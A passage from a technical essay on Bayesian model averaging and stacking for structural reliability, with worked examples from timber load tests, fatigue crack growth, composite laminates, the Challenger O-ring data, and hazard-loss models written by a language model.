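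Their 95 per cent intervals avoid most of these problems, since they contain the estimates of all three models. For house loads, the US model's β is also very close to the BMA estimate, even though the model fits the tests badly and has no weight in the average. In the earlier paper, Wong suggested looking at the range of results across the models and perhaps combining them with some expert judgement. Because this split is so fragile, the range is probably more useful to a designer than the average.

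### Revising the weights after each inspection

The timber tests are finished, so the model weights will change only if someone tests more boards. Inspectors can, however, measure a crack in an aircraft or a bridge repeatedly. Zhang and Mahadevan (2000), in *Model uncertainty and Bayesian updating in reliability-based inspection*, combined two competing models of crack growth and used inspection results to update the models, their parameters and the estimated reliability of the structure.

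In an invented example of the updating, two models start with equal weights. Model A predicts that a crack will be 5.0 mm long at the next inspection and model B predicts 6.0 mm, both with a normally distributed error of 0.5 mm. The inspector measures 5.3 mm. This result is 2.2 times as probable under A, so A's weight rises to 0.69. Starting from this measurement, A predicts 7.0 mm for the following inspection and B predicts 8.6 mm. The inspector measures 7.4 mm, which is 13 times as probable under A, so A's weight rises to 0.97.

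Suppose the probability of failure within the next year is 1 in 1,000 under A and 20 in 1,000 under B. If we keep these two figures fixed, the average falls from 10.5 in 1,000 before the inspections to 6.9 after the first and 1.6 after the second. In practice, each measurement also updates the parameters of both models, so the two failure probabilities would change too.

### Reversible-jump and nested sampling

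An engineer who wants new weights after every inspection needs a quick way to estimate the marginal likelihoods. *Model selection, updating, and averaging for probabilistic fatigue damage prognosis* (Guan, Jha and Liu, 2011) uses reversible-jump MCMC. Ordinary MCMC samples the parameter values of one model. The reversible-jump version also moves between models, and the share of steps it spends in each model estimates that model's posterior weight. If 7,000 of 10,000 steps fall in model A, its weight is about 0.7.

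The difficulty is that the models may have different numbers of parameters. The Paris–Erdogan law has two, C and m. Forman's law, which adds the effect of the mean load and the material's resistance to fracture, has a third, K_c:

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ / [(1 − R)K_c − ΔK]

where R is the ratio of the lowest to the highest stress in a cycle. As the crack approaches the size at which the plate snaps, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted growth accelerates without limit. To jump from Paris's law to Forman's, the algorithm draws a random number to supply the missing parameter and converts C and m into suitable values for the new equation. A jump in the other direction reverses the conversion and discards the extra number. The algorithm accepts or rejects each jump with a probability that keeps the time spent in each model proportional to its posterior weight.

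A single run yields the weights, the parameters and the averaged forecast. In the tutorial *Uncertainty Management in Prognostics*, Liu (2010) applied the method to crack measurements on 2024-T3 aluminium alloy, with three candidate models: Paris's law, Forman's law and McEvily's law, which includes a threshold. The data strongly supported Paris's and McEvily's laws over Forman's, with slightly more support for McEvily's than for Paris's. Liu adds that this result holds only for these data.

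Reversible-jump sampling has a weakness when failure probabilities are small. A run of 10,000 steps may never visit a model with a weight of 1 in 10,000, yet that model can dominate the average if it predicts a high enough probability of failure.

Nested sampling avoids this by estimating each model's marginal likelihood separately. The algorithm draws N random points from the prior for the parameters. It then repeatedly removes the point with the lowest likelihood and adds a new random point with a higher one. Each replacement multiplies the share of the prior that the points occupy by about e^(−1/N). With 100 points, about 37 per cent of the prior remains after 100 replacements and about 1 part in 22,000 after 1,000. To estimate the marginal likelihood, the algorithm multiplies the likelihood of each removed point by the share of the prior removed with it, and adds up the results.

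*Model selection, updating and prediction of fatigue crack propagation using nested sampling* (Ben Abdessalem, 2017) used this method to compare the Paris and Forman laws on a well-known set of crack-growth measurements from 68 identical aluminium plates. Data from thirty of the plates supplied the priors for the parameters, and a separate plate served as the test. The study reports each law's log marginal likelihood after one to five early measurements of the test plate. The table converts these values into Bayes factors, and into weights that assume equal prior probabilities for the two laws.

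| Measurements used | Bayes factor, Paris to Forman | Weight of Paris's law | Weight of Forman's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The second measurement shifted weight toward Forman's law, under which it was twice as probable, and the third shifted weight back toward Paris's, under which it was 3.5 times as probable. Ben Abdessalem describes the evidence for Paris's law as weak throughout, partly because the study calculates the logarithm of the Bayes factor by dividing one logarithm by the other instead of subtracting. Calculated correctly, the Bayes factor is "substantial" evidence on the study's own scale after every measurement except the second. Averaging is still reasonable because Forman's law keeps a weight of 0.13.

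Forman's law is also worth keeping because earlier work by Ben Abdessalem and others found that it describes the final stage of crack growth better than Paris's law, which considerably underestimates how fast the crack grows then. All five measurements come from the early stage, where they give good reason to favour Paris's law. But the plate fails in the final stage, so the weight on Forman's law may well be too low.

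### Five models of a composite laminate

In *Bayesian model selection and parameter estimation for fatigue damage progression models*, Chiachío, Chiachío and colleagues (2015) studied carbon-fibre laminate. This material gradually loses stiffness as many tiny cracks form in the resin between the fibres, and it does not usually fail from one growing crack. In the test they analysed, crack density rose from 98 per metre after 10 load cycles to 425 per metre after 100,000, by which time the laminate had lost 12 per cent of its stiffness.

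They compared five models of how the cracks reduce stiffness. Three are versions of shear-lag analysis, a one-dimensional approximation of how stress passes from cracked layers to intact ones. The fourth, a variational model, calculates the stress in two dimensions, and the fifth calculates the loss of stiffness from how far each crack opens. All five use the same modified form of Paris's law to predict how quickly new cracks form.

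| Model | Average fit (log₁₀) | Penalty (log₁₀) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shear-lag | −6.26 | 3.73 | 0.745 |
| Two-dimensional shear-lag | −6.58 | 4.22 | 0.115 |
| Interlaminar shear-lag | −7.74 | 8.88 | 0.0000002 |
| Variational | −6.25 | 4.47 | 0.139 |
| Crack-opening | −6.21 | 7.95 | 0.00005 |

The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the fit minus the penalty. The fit is the average log-likelihood over the posterior, and the penalty measures how far the data shifted the parameters from their prior. The crack-opening model fits the data best, but only by a factor of 1.1 over the classical model, and its penalty is larger by a factor of about 17,000.

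Chiachío and colleagues invoke Ockham's razor, but the penalty on a model depends on its priors as well as its equations. The interlaminar model's tiny weight is partly due to a wide prior on one property of the thin resin layer between plies, about which they had little information.

All five models also needed a correction to their predicted stiffness of between 2.9 and 4.9 percentage points, which is large compared with the total loss of 12 points. Chiachío and colleagues suggest that delamination, the separation of the layers, explains part of this correction. They had cut a notch in the specimen that encouraged delamination, but none of the five models includes delamination. The weight of 0.745 therefore belongs to the best of five incomplete models, on a single laminate, and Chiachío and colleagues call for tests on other layouts before anyone generalises.

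### A forecast against the observed crack

Yuan and Liu (2018), in *Bayesian combination forecasting for fatigue reliability of aircraft structures*, compared a combined forecast with what happened. Their data come from 30 plates of an aluminium alloy common in aircraft, ten at each of three stress levels, with seven crack measurements per plate. The three candidate models are versions of one equation,

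da/dt = Q aᵇ

where a is the length of the crack and Q a growth rate that varies from plate to plate. Aircraft engineers usually set b to 1, which makes the crack grow exponentially. Yuan and Liu also tried 0.9 and 1.1, with a prior probability of one third for each value.

For one plate at the lowest stress, they fitted the models to the first six measurements and forecast the seventh. They also calculated the probability that the crack would have reached 10 mm, which they defined as failure, by the seventh measurement.

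| Model | Weight | Forecast crack length | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.338 | 4.18 mm | 0.0001 |
| b = 0.9 | 0.329 | 4.49 mm | 0.0015 |
| b = 1.1 | 0.333 | 4.64 mm | 0.0260 |
| Combined, as published | | 4.29 mm | 0.0115 |
| Combined, from the weights shown | | 4.43 mm | 0.0092 |
| Observed | | 4.65 mm | |

The published combination does not follow from the published weights. With those weights, the forecast is 0.22 mm too short, compared with 0.47 mm for the usual exponential model and less than 0.02 mm for b = 1.1. Averaging did better than the usual model but worse than the best one, which nobody could have identified beforehand from three almost equal weights. However, a single crack is weak evidence, because each model's forecast had a standard deviation of more than 1 mm. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the distribution of growth rates came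 from all ten plates at that stress level, including the one whose crack was being forecast.

The three models forecast crack lengths within half a millimetre of each other, so an inspector with a ruler may not be able to tell them apart. But the highest failure probability is 260 times the lowest, and the model with b = 1.1 supplies 94 per cent of the average.

The weights also change from plate to plate. The weight of b = 0.9 is 0.79 for a plate at the middle stress level and 0.66 for one at the highest. Yet Yuan and Liu introduce b as a constant that does not depend on the stress level. If that is right, evidence about b from one plate applies to all the others, and the likelihoods should be multiplied together. Doing this for the three plates whose likelihoods they publish gives b = 0.9 a weight of 0.92 and b = 1.1 a weight of less than 0.01. The failure probability of the first plate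 then falls almost sixfold, from 0.0092 to 0.0016. The result therefore depends on whether b is a property of the alloy or of the individual plate, which the BMA formula cannot determine.

### Turning damage equations into probabilities

These studies all had recorded outcomes to score the models against. The timber study had 1,694 broken boards, and the aluminium studies had dozens of plates with measured cracks. The composite study had 13 successive measurements of one laminate, and its priors were based largely on known properties of the material. The models in these studies also gave each outcome a probability, which a damage equation does not do by itself. For given values of C and m, Paris's law predicts one crack length, so any other measurement would strictly refute it.

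Engineers therefore add a description of the scatter. In the US and Canadian timber models, the properties of the boards vary at random. In the crack and composite studies, the measured value equals the predicted value plus a normally distributed error. The description of scatter affects the weights as much as the damage equation does. If the assumed error is large, the data are about equally probable under every model, and the weights stay near their prior values. If it is too small, a trivial difference in fit can reduce a good model's weight to almost zero.

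The usual assumption that errors are independent carries a similar risk. Liu's tutorial shows that crack growth is highly correlated across lengths, so a crack that grows faster than average at one length tends to do so at others. Fitting C and m to each plate removes some of this correlation. If the rest is substantial, five measurements of one crack contain less information than five independent ones, and multiplying their likelihoods as if they were independent will usually make the weights too extreme. Testing more plates fixes this, but measuring the same crack more often does not.

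## Predicting beyond the tested range

Extrapolation means predicting what will happen outside the range of the data. Engineers extrapolate in time when they use four-year timber tests to predict fifty years of service, and in temperature, load or size when a structure faces untested conditions. Posterior weights can be a poor guide for such predictions.

### Models that agree wherever there are data

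Models that assign the same probability to the data keep their prior weights, however many tests are run. This happens with Miner's rule and Leve's variant when the tests use a constant load. The weight each model gets in a prediction outside the tested range then depends only on the prior.

Suppose a factory has tested its anchors at loads of up to 10 kilonewtons, where two models, A and B, both give a failure probability of 2 per cent. At 12 kilonewtons, model A still gives 2 per cent, but model B, in which the steel starts to yield, gives 60 per cent. An engineer who began with equal weights on the models predicts a failure probability of 31 per cent at this higher load, and a colleague who began with a weight of 0.9 on model A predicts 7.8 per cent. Another million tests at 10 kilonewtons or less would not bring their predictions closer. A single failure at 12 kilonewtons would give a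 Bayes factor of 30 in favour of B.

Real models seldom agree exactly, but a small disagreement takes many tests to detect. If one model correctly predicts a failure rate of 5 per cent and another predicts 5.5 per cent, reaching a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of the first takes about 12,000 tests on average.

### Twenty-three flights and a forecast of 31°F

The space shuttle Challenger was lost shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that the cause was the failure of the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster rocket. The shuttle's two boosters had six of these "field joints" between them, and each joint had a primary rubber O-ring with a secondary one behind it. Hot gas sometimes ate into a primary O-ring, which engineers called erosion, and sometimes leaked past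 it, which they called blow-by. Erosion had occurred in 7 of the 138 field joints on the 23 earlier flights, all of which landed safely.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, the forecast temperature was 31°F (about −1°C). Earlier flights had launched at temperatures between 53 and 81°F. In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) call this "enormous extrapolation" the crux of the problem.

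Within the range of temperatures flown, erosion was fairly clearly more common on colder flights. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, a National Academies proposal for ranking shuttle hazards written after the accident, records erosion in at least one field joint on all four flights below 65°F, but on only two of the nineteen warmer ones. The six flights with erosion ranged from 53 to 70°F and show little trend on their own. Teaching notes from the University of Waterloo use the case to illustrate the mistake of judging a trend from part of the data.

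Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) analysed all 23 flights with a single model, a logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of erosion changes in a straight line with temperature. The National Academies fitted a similar model, which for the leak-test pressure used on the later flights comes to

ln[p / (1 − p)] = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the probability that a given primary O-ring erodes and t is the temperature in °F. This gives 0.03 at 70°F, 0.33 at 53°F and 0.95 at 31°F, with a 90 per cent interval at 31°F from 0.5 to 1.

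Draper calculated that Dalal and colleagues' result contains about as much information as observations of three field joints at 31°F. He considered this too much, since no shuttle had flown within 22°F of that temperature, and he reanalysed the same data with six models instead of one.

### Six models of O-ring erosion

Three of the models use temperature alone and differ only in the formula that turns a straight line into a probability. The logit model uses the log odds, as in the formula above, the probit uses Φ⁻¹(p), and the complementary log-log uses ln[−ln(1 − p)]. A fourth model adds the pressure used to test the joints for leaks, and a fifth adds the square of the temperature so that the curve can bend. The sixth has no temperature effect, because some of those involved in the launch decision believed that temperature didn't matter. Draper gave each model a prior probability of one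 sixth and calculated the weights with a variant of BIC.

| Model | Weight | Mean erosion probability at 31°F | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.282 | 0.971 | 0.009 |
| Logit | 0.286 | 0.900 | 0.0227 |
| Probit | 0.300 | 0.854 | 0.0327 |
| Logit with leak-test pressure | 0.064 | 0.878 | 0.0307 |
| Logit with temperature squared | 0.063 | 0.537 | 0.204 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.0003 |
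| Average | | 0.88 | 0.0473 |

The first five curves nearly coincide over the temperatures flown. The largest Bayes factor among the first three models is 1.06, so the flights give no reason to prefer any of them. At 31°F, however, the chance that a joint avoids erosion is 3 per cent under the first model, 10 per cent under the second and 15 per cent under the third.

The flights counted heavily against the no-effect model, because its predictions differ from those of the other models at temperatures where shuttles had flown. Suppose a manager had started 90 per cent sure that temperature made no difference and had divided the other 10 per cent equally among the other five models. With Draper's figures, the manager's confidence that temperature made no difference should have fallen to about 18 per cent, and the averaged erosion probability at 31°F would have been 0.73.

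Averaging left the mean at 0.88, the same as Dalal and colleagues' estimate, but raised the variance from 0.028 to 0.0473. Uncertainty within the models accounts for 0.0338 of the new variance, and disagreement between them for 0.0135. The 90 per cent interval widened from (0.5, 1) to (0.33, 1). By Draper's measure, the 23 flights now provided only about as much information as one joint observed at 31°F. Engineers would have learned more about the coming launch by firing a single booster with its three joints held at that temperature than from all the flights.

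### Where the extra spread comes from

Draper's wider interval represents the uncertainty better than the single model's, but it depends heavily on one unlikely model. The version with temperature squared has 6 per cent of the weight but contributes about 43 per cent of the total variance. If that model is removed and the other weights are rescaled, the variance drops back to 0.028.

This model is so uncertain at 31°F because its curve can reverse direction, with erosion becoming less likely again in severe cold. Murray Aitkin left the model out for roughly this reason in a published comment on Draper's paper. An engineer who is sure that cold makes the seals worse would also leave it out and end up almost as confident as Dalal and colleagues.

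The prior over the models matters just as much. Four of the six models use a straight line in temperature, so equal priors give straight lines two thirds of the prior probability. If an analyst instead splits one third among the four straight-line models and gives one third each to the temperature-squared model and the model with no temperature effect, the posterior weight of the temperature-squared model rises from 0.06 to 0.21, the mean falls to 0.81 and the variance doubles to 0.094. Both priors look neutral, and an analyst cannot tell from the flight data which is better.

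Michael Lavine had already criticised the single-model analysis in 1991. He assumed little more than that joints erode independently and that erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls. At 53°F, two joints out of six had eroded. Under Lavine's assumptions, every erosion probability at 31°F from 0.33 to 1 fits the flight data equally well, so the data give only a lower bound. That bound is uncertain, because a true rate of 10 per cent would produce two or more eroded joints out of six about one time in nine. John Pratt, another commentator on the paper, thought the data established only that the probability at 31°F was at least about 10 per cent.

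Lavine also pointed out that Draper's method would become misleading with more data. If the shuttle had flown thousands of times above 53°F, the model that fitted best there would have received nearly all the weight, and its parameters would have been known almost exactly. The variance at 31°F would have shrunk towards zero, even though nobody had yet flown in the cold. Draper accepted the point and replied that analysts should add finer variations to the list of models as data accumulate. That helps only if the new variations make different predictions at 31°F, and analysts cannot learn from the flights how those predictions should differ.

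### From erosion to the loss of the shuttle

An erosion probability of 0.88 does not mean that the shuttle had an 88 per cent chance of being destroyed. The National Academies trace one route from erosion to disaster, with a probability for each step:

- The primary O-ring erodes, with a probability of 0.95 at 31°F.
- Gas then leaks past it. This had happened in 7 of 24 cases of erosion, counting the boosters' nozzle joints as well as the field joints, which gives 0.29.
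- The secondary O-ring erodes too, which had happened in 2 of 7 cases of erosion with blow-by, again about 0.29.
- The secondary O-ring fails. Nobody had seen this happen, so there was no frequency to use, and the National Academies take 0.25 purely as an example.

They assume that the shuttle is lost if both rings in any joint fail. Multiplying the four probabilities gives each joint about a 2 per cent chance of failure, and with six joints the chance of losing the shuttle is about 11 per cent. The table gives the results for other erosion probabilities.

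| Temperature and source of the erosion probability | Erosion probability per joint | Chance of losing the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 31°F, single model | 0.95 | 11.3% |
| 31°F, average of six models | 0.88 | 10.5% |
| 31°F, lower end of the averaged interval | 0.33 | 4.1% |
| 60°F, single model | 0.13 | 1.6% |

The invented 0.25 affects the absolute figures much more than the comparison between rows. Even at the lower end of the averaged interval, launching at 31°F was more than twice as dangerous as waiting for a day at 60°F. The true gap was probably larger, because the calculation includes the effect of cold only on the first step. An engineer at the booster manufacturer had warned the evening before the launch that cold would make the rings seal more slowly, and that the secondary ring might then not seal at all.

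Draper's distributions suggest that averaging leaves the case against launching about as strong as before, although he writes that it only reinforces the case. The chance that the erosion probability at 31°F is below 0.1 rises from less than 0.1 per cent under the single model to about 3 per cent under the average, which is still far too low to justify a launch. The wider interval could matter a great deal in other decisions. For example, if a launch were acceptable at any erosion probability below 0.4, an interval of (0.5, 1) would rule it out, but one of (0.33, 1) would not.

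### What was known about cold rubber

The strongest reason to expect trouble at 31°F came from measurements of rubber. A chart in the Rogers Commission's hearings gives the hardness of an O-ring as 70 on the durometer scale at 70°F and up to 85 at 20°F. A harder ring springs back more slowly to fill a gap. The launch temperature was between these two measurements, so it was within the tested range for hardness, though far outside it for erosion. After the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated this loss of springiness with a glass of ice water, which is at 32°F. Teitel recounts in an article for History.com that Feynman twisted a small O-ring in a vise and dipped it in the water, and that it kept its twisted shape when he took it out.

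Knowledge of this kind gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Draper notes that on the night before the launch there were no sufficiently relevant studies of how quickly the rings lost their resilience between 53 and 31°F. The direction is still very useful because it rules out the optimistic curves, in which erosion levels off or declines in the cold, and so we should expect at least as much erosion at 31°F as was recorded at 53°F. We could not have learned this from any of the six weights, since the flights fit a curve in which erosion falls again in the cold about as well as one in which it keeps rising.

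Physical knowledge also affects which data belong in the analysis. The National Academies list ground firings of booster motors at 40, 45 and 49°F that damaged no O-rings, but both they and Draper fitted only the flight data. If each motor had three field joints, as the boosters did, these firings add nine undamaged joints in the temperature range where flight data were missing. The fitted logistic curve puts the probability of nine undamaged joints at those temperatures below 1 in 1,000, whereas the no-effect model puts it at about 60 per cent. Including the firings would therefore have moved considerable weight towards the no-effect model and flatter curves.

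There is a physical reason to leave out the ground firings. Investigators suspected that the leak test before each flight blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, giving hot gas a path to the rubber. The records show no leak-test pressure for the ground firings. If the investigators were right, the O-rings on the ground survived because less gas reached them, and their survival is weak evidence about the effect of cold. Whether to include the ground firings therefore depends on how gas moves through a joint, and that decision could change the model weights more than Draper's choice among three formulas.

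The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature in its flight experience. Its liaison at the launch site, Allan McDonald, told the Rogers Commission that the data on temperature were "not totally conclusive" but pointed in the wrong direction, and that the forecast temperature was far outside the company's experience. NASA asked for a reassessment, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections.

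Statisticians usually try to avoid extrapolating. *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook* (He, 2008), an editorial on a later analysis of the O-rings, describes learning to "shy away" from it as a matter of principle, but adds that investors cannot, because keeping a share is also a decision. Thiokol's engineers, however, could avoid extrapolating by waiting for a warmer day.

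## When none of the models is right

Posterior weights can also be misleading well inside the tested range when every model on the list is wrong, which engineers often know to be the case. All five laminate models, for instance, left out delamination.

### Closed, complete and open problems

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, distinguish three situations:

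- In an M-closed problem, the true process is one of the models on the list, although nobody knows which.
- In an M-complete problem, the true process is not on the list, but the analysts have a fuller model that they believe. They use the listed models because these are easier to compute or explain. An engineer might trust a detailed simulation of a crack but use Paris's law because the simulation takes weeks.
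- In an M-open problem, nobody can write the true process down at all, for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is M-open only if nobody can even conceive of a true model. A model's prior probability then cannot be the probability that the model is true, so Le and Clarke treat it as a "pseudo-belief", the weight one would give the model for prediction. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) likewise interprets a posterior weight as the probability that a model is the most useful one on the list.

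Miner's rule and Paris's law are deliberate simplifications, so problems in structural reliability are rarely M-closed. BMA still assigns weights to the candidate models, and those weights behave oddly as the data grow.

### How the weight settles on a wrong model

With enough data, BMA puts nearly all the weight on the model whose predictions are closest to the truth, even if that model is poor, as in the example of the 300 failed anchors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this closeness. Each outcome has a true probability and a probability under the model, and the divergence is the average logarithm of the first divided by the second, over the outcomes that the true process generates. It is zero for a perfect model.

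If two models have divergences D₁ and D₂, each observation adds D₂ − D₁, on average, to the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the first. A difference of 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 observations.

If the two models are equally wrong, chance decides between them. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, take a fair coin and two models of it, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so with equal priors the odds are

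1.5^(heads − tails)

After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. If there are 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the odds are 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, to 1 in favour of the 0.6 model. A second run with 100 more tails than heads would give the same odds in favour of the 0.4 model. Both models keep a weight above 1 per cent only if heads and tails differ by no more than about 11, which becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows.

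| Tosses | Chance that both models keep a weight above 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Before the first toss, the equally weighted average of the two models gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. After 10,000 tosses, BMA usually puts nearly all its weight on one model and gives heads a probability close to 0.4 or 0.6, so the data have made its forecast worse. Reading the weights as probabilities of usefulness does not help here, because the two models are equally useful.

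A slightly better model eventually receives nearly all the weight, but this can take a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 model with a 0.42 model. After 1,000 tosses, the logarithm of the Bayes factor in its favour averages 7.4, with a standard deviation of 11.5. In 14.8 per cent of such experiments, the worse model receives more than 99 per cent of the weight. The chance of this stays above 1 per cent until about 11,600 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This overconfidence occurs only when the models err in opposite directions. If the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, the better one prevails without such reversals.

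Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. One study compared nine versions of a standard model of the economy and gave one a weight of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 artificial datasets by randomly drawing blocks of the original data with replacement, and recalculated the weights for each. In 35 per cent of the datasets, one version received a weight above 0.99, but five different versions did so across those datasets. In a study of brain scans from 25 people, the weights implied complete certainty about which region receives speech first, but some resampled groups of the same people supported another region just as conclusively.

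Oelrich and colleagues also worked out that, for linear regression, the Bayes factor varies most from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they are flexible in different directions, and when they understate the scatter in the data. Damage models can easily meet the first condition, because engineers want the set of models to cover different mechanisms.

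An analyst can detect a bad list of models by checking each one against the data. Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, recommend posterior predictive checks, in which a computer simulates new datasets from a fitted model and the analyst looks for systematic differences from the real data. For 10,000 tosses, the 0.6 model predicts 6,000 heads with a standard deviation of 49. The actual count of 5,050 is 19 standard deviations below that, so the model fails the check even though it has nearly all the weight. The check covers only features that the analyst thinks to compare, and only situations for which there are data.

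### Stacking

Stacking gives up on finding the right model and looks for the combination that predicts best. In the version that Yao and colleagues propose, it takes three steps:

1. Fit each model to all the observations except one, and record the probability it gives to the one left out. Repeat this for every observation.
2. Choose weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that give the combined forecast the best average score on the left-out observations.
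3. Fit each model to all the data and average the predictions with these weights.

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the combined forecast gave to what happened, so the second step finds the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)]

where y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation yᵢ. Refitting every model n times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues estimate the left-out probabilities from a single fit and refit only where a diagnostic warns that the estimate is unreliable.

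For the coin that landed heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses, the best combined forecast gives heads a probability of 0.505. Stacking produces this forecast with weights of 0.475 on the 0.4 model and 0.525 on the 0.6 model. BMA multiplies each model's probabilities across all the tosses before comparing the models. Stacking takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities for each toss before multiplying, so it can keep two models whose errors offset each other.

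Yao and colleagues compared the methods in several simulations. In the simplest, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the eight candidates had the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8. BMA converged on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking mixed several candidates and predicted new data better, except when the sample was very small. It still could not reproduce the true distribution, because mixing candidates with different means produces a wider spread than the truth.

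They also added copies of the candidate with mean 4 to the list. BMA gave the copies more and more weight and its forecasts got worse, while stacking's forecasts hardly changed. Stacking thus avoids the problem that near-copies cause in BMA with equal priors.

In another simulation, the outcome depended on fifteen variables, but each candidate model used only one. Stacking gave the best forecasts of the seven methods tested. BMA did better than picking a single model, but this advantage shrank as the sample grew because BMA put more of its weight on one model.

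More surprisingly, BMA also did badly in an M-closed test, where one candidate model, containing all fifteen variables, was correct. With up to 200 observations, BMA failed to find this model, although most of the other methods did. Yao and colleagues blame the wide priors on the parameters, which heavily penalised the larger models. This is evidence against BMA with careless priors more than against BMA itself, but analysts often use wide priors by default.

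Stacking has less theoretical support in M-open problems than simulation results may suggest. Le and Clarke prove that stacking weights come to minimise the expected loss of the combined forecast as the data grow, but their proof covers only M-complete problems. If there is no true model even in principle, the expected loss is undefined, and the case for stacking is that it has worked in tests.

### Stacking models written by a language model

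A list of models written by a language model is a good test of stacking, because nobody has reason to think that the list contains the true model. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a written description of how to forecast US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods or wildfires, and had it write 250 candidate statistical models. For each hazard, they used data from 20 counties to fit the models that ran, and tested the combined forecasts on 10 other counties. They also added a penalty that pulls the stacking weights towards the BMA weights.

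| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, BMA | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put practically all its weight on one model for each hazard, while stacking divided the weight between two. For hurricanes, the model BMA favored was not among the three with the most weight under stacking. Yet the forecasts scored almost the same, with a largest difference of 0.025. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) note in *To select or not to select* that a difference of 4 or less on such a score can mean that two models predict equally well.

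Bhide and colleagues think the wider spread of weights represents the uncertainty better, but concede that their experiments do not establish this. Ten counties are too few to settle the question. Still, a very different set of weights did just as well, which is a good reason to distrust a weight of 1.000.

### What stacking needs

Stacking requires many outcomes of the kind it predicts. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of the scores for left-out observations were poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. This requirement is much harder to meet for rare failures.

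Suppose two models put the yearly failure probability of a type of bridge at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 100 such bridges have stood for a year without a failure. BMA hardly changes its equal prior weights, which become 0.48 and 0.52, and the averaged failure probability is 5.3 in 10,000. Stacking puts all its weight on the 1-in-10,000 model, because the lower forecast scores better on a record without failures. If one of 1,000 bridges had failed during the year, stacking would have put all its weight on the 1-in-1,000 model.

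The outcomes must also come from conditions like those being forecast. The hemlock tests broke more than enough boards to stack the three timber models for loads lasting up to four years, but for a fifty-year forecast the stacking weights could be just as wrong as the BMA weights. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) likewise computes stacking weights for models of rare extreme events by scoring them on the available observations.

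One way to avoid choosing between fixed weights, which Yao and colleagues prefer, is to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. For the coin, this could be a model that allows any probability of heads, and its estimate would settle near 0.505 without stacking. Riha and colleagues found that large models typically predicted new data as well as smaller ones, or better, despite their reputation for fitting noise, if their priors kept the predictions sensible as the model grew. This approach is difficult for damage models because someone has to invent an equation that contains both rival models.

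*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) applies an idea like stacking to the parameters inside a model. It weights each parameter value roughly by the share of the data that the value describes best. The weight gathers on one value if the model is right, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, but stays spread out if the model is wrong, however much data arrives. The method has no simple rule for updating the old weights with one new observation, which makes it less convenient for an inspector who measures a crack every few months.

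### Leaving room for "other"

Stacking makes better use of the models on the list, but it cannot add a missing one. Analysts could reserve some probability for "other", meaning whatever nobody has thought of, but they would have to decide how much to reserve and where to put it. Draper writes, "This problem has no solution." His example is a forecaster in the late 1960s deciding how much probability to give a scenario like the 1973 oil embargo.

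Bayes' rule cannot determine how much weight to give "other", the possibility that none of the listed models is right, because "other" has no marginal likelihood. It also provides no failure probability to include in the average. If an engineer reserves 1 per cent for "other", and the listed models give an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the total could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000, if "other" never leads to failure, to about 1 in 100, if it always does. Engineers who set the weights by expert judgement face the same problem, because their list of models may also be incomplete.

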